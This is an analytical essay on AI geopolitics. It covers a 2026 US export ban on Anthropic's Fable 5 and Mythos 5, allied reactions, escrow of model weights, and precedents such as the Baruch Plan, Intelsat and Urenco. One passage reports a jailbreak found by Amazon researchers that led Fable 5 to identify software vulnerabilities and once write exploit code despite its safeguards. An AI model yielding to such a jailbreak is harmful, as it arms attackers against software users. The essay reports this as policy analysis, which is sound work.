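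President Trump visited the Gulf the same week, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. That is as much power as Belfield expects a single frontier training run to draw in 2030. The Emirates promised to tighten their rules against diverting American technology and to invest in American data centres on at least the same scale. In November the Commerce Department approved sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The security and reporting requirements on these sales are meant to keep the chips away from China, but no published condition stops the buyers from training large models of their own.

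The United States had chips that the United Arab Emirates badly wanted, and it asked the Emirates to guard them and spend money in America. The Emirates were the obvious state to ask for more, because they had already renounced uranium enrichment under an agreement with Washington and their companies were among the few outside the United States and China trying to reach the AI frontier.

The administration has two broader programmes. One promotes exports of the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications. The other, Pax Silica, is a declaration on secure AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025 and 24 governments have joined. Kerry (2026) discusses both in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, and recalls that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios offered in February to help other countries achieve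 strategic autonomy. Importers have to buy American technology and members of Pax Silica have to co-operate on supply chains, but neither programme requires participants to give up their own models.

These are all exports or alliances with security conditions attached, and none of them rewards a state for renouncing frontier AI. They show how steady American supply has been, but not whether a government would accept such a bargain.

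### The cut-off of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary procedure for the government to examine the most capable models before release. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to help defenders find and fix software flaws.

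At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The directive covered people inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). There was no exception for allies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's account of his letter. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

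Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The partners were American organisations, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request.

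On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but foreign access to Mythos 5 took longer. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for a wider set of Glasswing partners, some of them abroad.

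### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Anthropic traces the ban to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government may also have feared that a group linked to China would use the flaw to reach Mythos, but this rests on anonymous sources, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

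Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that models already on the market could do the same work. In its later tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the ban withheld from allies a capability that a Chinese company was already offering.

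Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had strong reason to want this result. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding would be awkward for the department, which had imposed the ban. But the government did get a new filter from Anthropic, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also refuses more harmless programming requests than before.

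The way the department made the decision is harder to defend than the worry behind it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria for restoring access.

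The legal authority is doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals everywhere. Harvard Law Review also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export at all. Inside the United States, a company exports technology to a foreigner by releasing it, typically by sharing source code or something similar. Someone who uses a hosted model sees its answers but not its weights. The government could argue that distillation turns answers into technology, but the same rules do not count giving a foreigner compiled software as a release, even though an engineer can, with effort, reverse-engineer the source code.

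A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A country that depended on Fable 5 would still have lost service, even with a decent legal argument, because Anthropic complied with the controls within hours. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

### Reactions among allies

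British newspapers reported that Keir Starmer's government had asked Washington for an exemption and would not get one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* both rely on an unnamed source in The Telegraph who put the chance of an exemption at zero. DW reports the refusal as fact. But Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026). When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had sought assurances from Washington, the minister said only that it was in touch with the Americans, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The refusal is unproven, but Britain received no exemption and got Fable 5 back when everyone else did.

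Speakers in the same debate disagreed about what a dependent country should do. A peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, wanted Britain to train its own model, which he thought would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The minister preferred that Britain make parts of the supply chain that others cannot do without, and pointed to £1.1 billion for AI hardware. Her plan resembles the position of the Netherlands, whose bargaining power comes from ASML's machines rather than a Dutch model.

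Before the G7 summit in Evian, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the episode. He said it was what can happen with "overreliance on certain models", and that Canada would be at fault only if it failed to diversify (Fortune, 2026). At the summit, Emmanuel Macron looked for a way around the ban, leading talks with the other leaders and the heads of AI companies on supplying the strongest models through trusted partners (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology sovereignty, called the ban "another wake-up call" for Europe.

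Kerry saw a similar reaction in 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The distrust lasted far longer than the original shock. The administration later added safeguards for foreigners, but European judges have since struck down two successive agreements on sending data to the United States.

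The day after the ban, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as free of borders. A Japanese company, Sakana, promoted a new model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that none of this was coincidence. That can be true only of the marketing, since training a large model takes much longer than a day. They also report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Price probably explains more of that growth than the American letter does, but the letter gave governments, which care less about price, a reason to look at the same models.

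### A lever or a short safety measure

The ban is good evidence that Washington can use AI access as leverage. Lutnick cut off close allies in the same letter as everyone else, at very short notice, and kept the right to do it again. Seventeen months earlier, the diffusion rule would have favoured eighteen countries, including Britain, Canada and France. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes recurring flip-flopping, and a government planning ten years ahead has to worry about further changes.

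The other interpretation is that US officials panicked over a possible flaw and backed down once Anthropic had fixed it. The ban also applied to American users. The US government asked nothing of Britain, Canada or France, and only Anthropic made concessions. A ministry running its nurses' hotline on an older Anthropic model would not have been affected.

The second reading fits June better, but it is less convincing after September. That month, the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release, but it did not get the next version, Mythos 5.1. The White House reversed itself in October after a British minister lobbied it,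 according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. Washington had therefore restricted access twice within four months and backed down both times.

The value of an offer to a state depends on how often it expects such bans and whether it expects the next one to end. If hosted access is worth 50 a year, the 18-day outage itself meant a loss of about 2.5. But suppose the episode persuades a government that the arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, where it had assumed 95. The value of the ten-year offer described earlier then falls from 381 to 293, and the state with a programme worth 340 rejects an offer it would have accepted.

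Lutnick's ban provoked opposition at home because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans and had to cut off both. DW reports that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against it within days. If providers learn to verify nationality, promises of access could become harder to believe, because the next ban could spare American customers and few of them would complain. Axios noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

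### Weights in escrow

A recipient that fears being cut off by a future ban might ask for an AI equivalent of the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. The nuclear record suggests that such a reserve would need to be stocked in advance, held by a neutral party, released under fixed criteria, and backed by several suppliers.

For AI, the natural thing to stockpile is a model's weights. A custodian would hold an encrypted copy and hand it to the recipient if the supplier cut off the service. To protect the file from theft and political pressure, the supplier could split the decryption key among, say, five institutions in different countries, so that any three together could unlock it. The weights would be easy to store. A trillion of them, at one byte each, fit on a portable drive, whereas the bank in Kazakhstan holds 90 tonnes of uranium in steel cylinders. But theft would be harder to detect than with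 uranium, because a thief can copy a file without removing the original.

On the earlier figures, an escrow could add about 61 to the offer's expected value over the ten years. If hosted access is worth 50 a year and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, there is a 65 per cent chance that it ends within that time. When it ends, the recipient gets weights worth 50 in the first year, and their value halves each year after that.

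| Arrangement | Value over ten years | Answer from a state whose programme is worth 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access alone | 293 | Refuse |
| With an escrow that always works | 354 | Accept |
| With an escrow that works three times in four | 339 | Refuse |
| With an escrow whose model is a year old on release | 323 | Refuse |

Escrow can make the bargain work, but only if it is very reliable and the models in it are up to date. Donors could fill the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank once and leave it, but an AI supplier would have to deposit every new model, and each deposit would be another chance to break the promise. A supplier planning to cut a country off could stop making deposits a year earlier.

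Free models further reduce the value of escrow. Suppose, as before, that an open-weight model is worth 35 a year and keeps pace with the frontier. The escrowed weights would be worth 15 more than that model in the first year after release and less than it in the second. The escrow would then add only about 10 to the offer.

Putting model weights in escrow is also dangerous for the supplier. A utility that burns the bank's uranium has to come back for more, but the supplier cannot recall released weights. The weights may also give the recipient more than the public product does. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model, and an important part of what makes Fable 5 safer is a set of separate filters that check each request and answer. Anyone who held Fable 5's weights could run them without the filters. Some of the protection comes from the model's training, but a determined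 recipient could probably remove much of that too. Escrowing Fable 5 would therefore come close to escrowing Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted defenders.

The custodian could reduce this risk by running the model on chips that keep it encrypted even during use, so that the recipient could send questions and get answers but not read the weights. The escrow would then amount to hosted access from a second host. Engineers already use such chips to protect customers' data, but a government with the machines in its own building could spend years attacking them. The chip's maker also usually has to vouch for the hardware, and the main makers are American.

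A copy of the model held abroad would still be subject to American law. When Lutnick withdrew the June controls, he listed exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, so the Commerce Department evidently claims authority over transfers of the model between foreigners. A custodian in Geneva or Singapore would need permission in advance to pass the model on, like the permission Russia gave the IAEA for the uranium reserve at Angarsk. Congress could still change the law afterwards, as it did with the fuel supply for India's Tarapur reactors. But the custodian would already have the file and the keys, so the US government would have to threaten the people running it instead of just telling an American company to stop.

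### Computers, providers and a trigger

Weights are useless without chips to run them. By the earlier estimate, the nurses' hotline needs about 230 chips, and an economy in which every resident uses AI heavily needs 46,000. At $30,000 per chip, including installation, a reserve for the hotline would cost about $7 million. A reserve for the whole economy would cost about $1.4 billion, roughly nine times what donors paid for the IAEA's fuel bank. The larger reserve could also train a frontier-scale model in under a year, so the leader would want to monitor it.

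The chips in a reserve could do other work until the recipient needed them, but access would depend on who runs them. Lutnick's order applied to people by nationality, wherever the servers stood, so an American company's data centre outside Lisbon would have had to cut off Portuguese users too. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services, which RUSI cites as an attempt to reassure Brussels. The promise is useful, but a lawsuit takes months. For a reserve to work on the first day of a cutoff, local staff have to be able to run it without asking anyone abroad.

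Having several providers helps only if different governments control them. Suppose two companies each have a 5 per cent chance in any year of cutting a country off. The country would lose both in the same year about once in 400 years if the risks are independent, but once in 20 years if one government decides for both companies. In June the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic with a letter, and the administration slowed OpenAI with a request. A country that had signed with both would have kept their older models but had neither of the new ones.

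For a state that relies on American AI, a real second source would be a Chinese model, an open-weight model of any origin, or a model from one of Europe's smaller developers. If the state gave up its own programme under a deal with Washington, the deal might forbid the Chinese model. The state would also have to test the substitute before an emergency. A health ministry, for example, could find that two models with similar benchmark scores answer a question about a feverish infant quite differently.

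The condition that triggers release is the hardest part to write. The IAEA's criteria mostly concern the buyer, namely whether its supply has stopped and whether it is in good standing with the inspectors. In June, however, the alleged fault was in the product. If the rules had released Fable's weights after seven days without service, the custodian would have handed them over on 19 June, while the American government was still saying that the model's safeguards did not work, and no supplier would agree to that. A thirty-day trigger would not have been met. If the rules let the supplier suspend everything for security reasons, they would protect nobody, because a government can describe almost any cut-off of AI as a security measure.

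An agreement could fix in advance how serious a flaw must be before the supplier may suspend access. Anthropic has proposed a scale that could be used for this. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. The scale is still a draft that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners as a common industry standard. Developers could end up scoring flaws in their own models, so recipients would want their own experts to do some of the scoring. Those experts would need access to the models, which Washington can also block, as Britain's institute learned in September.

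A more modest reserve could work in layers:

- **On the first day,** the provider moves the recipient to an older model that the supplier has promised not to restrict. Anthropic does something like this already, because requests that Fable 5 refuses now go to Opus 4.8.
- **After a month,** the custodian starts running a sealed copy of a recent model, unless a joint panel has found a serious flaw in it.
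- **After six months,** the recipient gets the weights of a model that is at least a year old, to keep.

The supplier risks little at each step. The country secures a minimum level of AI service for its hospitals and tax offices, which matters a lot to a government that uses AI but never planned to build it. A government that gave up a serious AI programme would gain much less, because by the third step it would own a model about as good as those it could download for free.

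## Shared research institutions and votes as payment

A government that gives up a serious AI programme loses more than the use of good models. Its researchers gradually leave, it no longer knows what its rivals are building, and it has no say over how they use it. A seat in a joint research institution might make up for these other losses, but a reserve of older models does not. The abstaining state's engineers could work on the strongest models, its officials could see plans before they were carried out, and its vote could help stop the institution from cutting the country off.

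Employing a state's researchers in the joint institution can make the leader more likely to keep its promise. In the earlier example, three years without a programme cut the state's chance of building a frontier model to 5 per cent, so the leader could safely stop paying. If enough of the state's researchers had spent those years in the joint institution, the chance might have fallen only to 25 per cent. A new programme would then be worth (0.25 × 1,000) − 60 = 190 to the state, and the leader would have a reason to keep paying.

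The leader also gives up more by offering a seat than by offering hosted access, because a seat gives the other side knowledge and control. A seat is therefore a form of power sharing, and how much power the leader shares depends on the institution's rules about votes and technology. Governments have tried several combinations of these rules.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and spread those plants around the world. Only the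 Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought only the best-informed body could recognise misuse. The Authority could license states to run research reactors and, to some extent, to produce power.

This would have made inspection easier, because if only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be "an unambiguous danger signal". The same reasoning supports having one institution do all frontier AI training. Inspectors would only have to detect large training runs elsewhere, without judging whether they were safe.

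The order of the steps favoured the United States. It would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how only once the control system was working, whereas one of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey every country's uranium. Baruch also wanted no state to have a veto over punishing violators. The American report on which he based his plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

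Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with an immediate treaty banning atomic weapons. He also argued that touching national sovereignty would threaten the whole future of the United Nations, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. He gave his fullest explanation in February 1947, when he told the UN Security Council that the plan would secure a monopoly for one country and postpone the ban on bombs indefinitely (*Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He accused the Americans of using continued bomb production to apply political pressure.

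Gromyko had reason to worry about losing the veto. The Atomic Energy Commission approved its report at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In an Authority with similar members and no veto, the United States would usually have got its way.

Better voting rules might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A state that close to a bomb would have needed a very generous offer to stop, and this one came from the rival it feared. The Wilson Center documents show some Soviet movement on inspection. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control, after the Americans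 criticised the Soviet position for leaving it out. But he also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly, so the concession may have been mostly for show.

Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy, draw the lesson for AI that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. That is a good reason to give rivals real votes, but the Soviet case suggests that votes may not be enough for a rival that is about to develop the technology on its own.

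### CERN, Intelsat and Urenco

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income but have one vote each, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Slovakia. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Equal votes are easier to accept when nobody can sell the laboratory's discoveries or use them in war. Members also lose fairly little by leaving. Spain left in the late 1960s, could still read everything CERN published, and rejoined in 1983.

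Publishing everything would not work for a laboratory whose membership is payment for giving up frontier AI, because every state would get the models whether or not it joined, including those the leader most wanted to keep from having them. In July 2023 *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, proposed a CERN-like institution only for safety research. It would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models to work on reducing the risks. A separate Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would bring the strongest systems to countries that lacked them. Ho and colleagues suggested, more speculatively, that these benefits could persuade states to join a system of AI governance. They expected the Collaborative to have trouble spreading a technology that also has military uses.

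Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent because its product was valuable and its members gave something up. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone but chose partners, mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their money, and free access to all inventions and technical data. In exchange, they accepted a single global system, which ruled out regional ones.

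Each member's votes depended on its use of the network, which the founders at first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. On fourteen important matters it also needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so it needed the support of at least one European country. But if members were still deadlocked over a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, it needed only another 8.5 per cent, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it by themselves. In practice members made most decisions unanimously.

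The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted the terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate, which it did. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States at 40 per cent of the votes however much it used the network. They also required COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, to hand over management by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate systems.

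The promise of more power later was credible because all sides expected American dominance to fade, which would strengthen the Europeans' position at the next negotiation. With AI, the leader may instead pull further ahead, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to make such a trade. A state that gave up its programme for a small vote now and a larger one later would face the commitment problem Powell described.

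Even in Intelsat, the limits on rival systems caused resentment. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after competition had driven down prices and the end of the Cold War had left the United States with much less reason to be generous.

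Urenco shares a technology much closer to weapons. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium together, although only Britain had nuclear weapons. Each country has a plant on its own soil. A committee of the three governments must agree unanimously on sensitive matters such as technology transfers, so each has a veto. Outsiders can buy the enriched uranium or even host a plant without learning how the centrifuges work. Those at Urenco's plant in New Mexico arrive as "black boxes" that the American side may not study. France kept its technology from Eurodif's foreign shareholders in much the same way.

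These rules came too late to prevent a serious leak. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project in 1972. He copied centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers, and returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 to help build its bomb. Pakistan had no vote or share in Urenco, but Khan's job gave him access to the documents. A joint AI laboratory would employ people from all its member states, and they could remember much of what they would need to continue the work at home.

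### A laboratory for two rivals

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the United States and China should jointly run the world's best AI laboratory, perhaps by merging companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They think an agreement simply to stop building frontier AI would fail because each country would lose economic growth and cures for diseases. A country that stops making warheads, by contrast, can spend the money on housing and health care.

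Sharing a model, however, would cost little, because anyone who has it can copy it almost for free. But each government might share a good model while hiding a better one. If the governments jointly owned the best laboratory, each would know it had the best model.

The laboratory would train one base model and fine-tune it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute roughly equally, because a government with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies of the model. A month earlier, Goldstein and Salib had suggested one American and one Chinese chief executive, equal control, and equal shares of the profits as tax revenue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025).

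Goldstein and Salib argue that the closer the race is, the more reason there is to call it off. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might as well run, but two runners at the starting line should agree not to. But Amodei and Aschenbrenner want the United States to be far ahead when it approaches its rival. Goldstein and Salib concede that racing makes sense for the leader if each further step ahead is worth more than the last, as it would be if AI sped up its own development. An American government that believed this, and believed it was ahead, would reject the shared laboratory.

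The equal split of compute would be especially hard for Washington to accept. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and China 231,000. To equalize them, the United States would have to hand over the equivalent of 424,000 chips, which on the earlier assumptions could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about 34 days. Goldstein and Salib ask for an equal split only of the compute used for inference, so the transfer would be smaller, but chips that run models can also train them.

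The laboratory would not try to prevent capability transfer. Goldstein and Salib describe the flow of ideas between the two countries' researchers as a benefit. Each government would have a version of the strongest model and would presumably decide alone how to use it. With equal control of the laboratory, either government could block the training of a model it thought too dangerous, but neither could stop the other from using an existing model for surveillance or cyberattacks.

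A government that left the arrangement would keep its chips and whatever its researchers had learned. If it held the weights of its version of the model, it would lose only later models. This helps with the commitment problem, because neither side has to wait years for the other to do its part. But the leader would permanently give up its advantage in return for restraint that could end at any time.

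Each government might also run a secret laboratory and use what its staff learned at the joint one. Goldstein and Salib reply that the strongest systems will probably need large industrial sites that are hard to hide, and that the two countries would need to be open only about their best models. They cite New START as a precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, though Goldstein and Salib admit that the inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

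### An Intelsat for AI

In a January 2026 note, Forethought adapted Intelsat's rules for a project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The note presents the proposal as tentative, with many details likely to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope that China might later join as an ordinary member.

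The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that did not train frontier models would receive 10 per cent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to other members, including companies. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

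The smaller founders would have less power under the two-thirds rule than they might expect, because companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent, the United States would hold at least 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. The United States could also block a major decision alone. The smaller founders would have to rely on the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which would let any four of them block one.

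Forethought's note also describes a bargain for states that stay outside the project. A state would be in good standing if it had verifiably not trained a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without permission and had not attacked members. It could buy hosted access and products developed with AI, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get a share of the 10 per cent, which the project would divide half equally among countries and half by population.

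If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and 190 countries qualified, the country with the nurses' hotline would receive about $324 million a year, or $32 for each of its ten million people. India would receive about $9 billion, or roughly $6 a person. This is a good deal for a country with no frontier programme, which gives up almost nothing by making the promise.

Non-member states would have no vote on the project. The members would decide whether a non-member was in good standing, and any state that was not would lose all AI-related trade. The states providing the benefits would also judge who qualified for them, which was one of the complaints states made about reactor fuel guarantees.

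Much of the design is meant to stop the United States from taking over. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches.

These protections might fail when the founders needed them most. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run a model, and a government that controlled the building and the staff could probably find a way to copy them. The company that trained the model would probably also be American. A smaller founder that left would have only one piece of an encrypted file, while the United States would have half the compute and most of the engineers.

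*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes a simpler arrangement, in which companies continue developing AGI, investors from many countries hold shares in them, and governments provide rules and protection against expropriation. These shares could be a generous payment, but a small foreign shareholder would have very little say over how the models were used.

### Middle powers that build their own

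The Oxford blueprint of November 2025 advises middle powers to build their own frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues wrote it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the contributors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Hatz. The blueprint calls these countries "bridge powers", meaning states with real strengths in AI that cannot afford to stay at the frontier alone. Such a state can rely on foreign systems, whose owners may cut it off or copy its data, or it can limit its use of them and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership like CERN or Airbus, the joint European aircraft maker, would let these states avoid both outcomes.

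Joint development makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. The blueprint projects these hardware costs for the leading projects:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

If ten countries split the cost of one training run and one new cluster in each of these years, each would spend about $5 billion over the four years. This estimate is probably too low, because the training figures leave out staff and a leading developer may carry out several such projects a year. The paper also reports that Amodei expected single training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2026, and it warns that its own projections are unreliable.

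Compute is a bigger obstacle. The blueprint puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. The G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025. If those chips did nothing else, they would need about six months to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together these could match it in about a month, though the leading developers will be using more compute by then. The blueprint acknowledges that most of the chips would still be American, so Washington could hold the project back by refusing to sell them.

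The blueprint is more hopeful about talent. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include people who grew up in those other countries and now work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave. The blueprint predicts that good salaries, large computers and a commitment to responsible development will attract enough of them.

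They also explain why bridge powers should not just wait for free models. Some open models trailed the best closed ones by only about three months in certain skills, but their licences can forbid military or commercial uses, and the authors expect governments to block the release of open models once they become dangerous enough. The offer of AI access therefore looks more valuable in their account than it would if free models kept improving.

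The possibility of such a partnership changes what a leader has to pay, even if nobody builds it. In the earlier example, a state with a 5 per cent chance of success had no reason to start a programme that cost 60, so the leader had no reason to pay it for restraint. Suppose that ten such states shared the cost, at 6 each, and together had a 30 per cent chance. Suppose also that each still valued success at 500, half the original prize, because every member could use the same model. The joint programme would be worth 144 to each of them, and the leader would have ten new states to pay. Forethought lists a threat to build an "Airbus for AGI" among the ways allies could press the United States for a share in the US project.

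The partnership would raise the same difficulties about control as the other designs. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether to license the models, host them centrally or publish them. They want appointed managers to run the project quickly under government supervision, because they think the search for consensus slowed some earlier projects. They also expect a partnership to have more difficulty withholding technology than a single state would, since its members have different interests. That would reassure a member that feared being cut off but worry a leader that wanted to limit the spread of frontier AI.

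A member that left would take its researchers with it and probably keep any data centre on its own territory. Partners that had contributed chips could therefore badly damage the project by leaving, which would give them more influence than their votes alone.

### Who makes the rules

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that sharing can reproduce the dependence of what they call the Global Majority, broadly the poorer countries where most people live. These countries have supplied genetic material for research but have usually not received a fair share of the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. This is a problem for Belfield's suggestion that agreements on genetic resources could be a model for AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect competition between the United States and China to leave these countries with little of the benefit now and no voice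 in AI governance later.

Countries with large markets may bargain harder. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand access to frontier models and the means to develop such systems locally. A leading state that pays others to forgo frontier development is trying to prevent such local development, but a joint laboratory employing Indian researchers might be an acceptable substitute.

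A second complaint is that the hierarchy could become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty fixed the set of recognised nuclear powers as of 1967, and an AI agreement might likewise fix the hierarchy of the mid-2020s. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is unrepresentative and "unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that nothing fairer may be feasible and that the alternative is a single nation making all the decisions. This is a reasonable argument for starting with a small group, but it does not justify keeping the group small.

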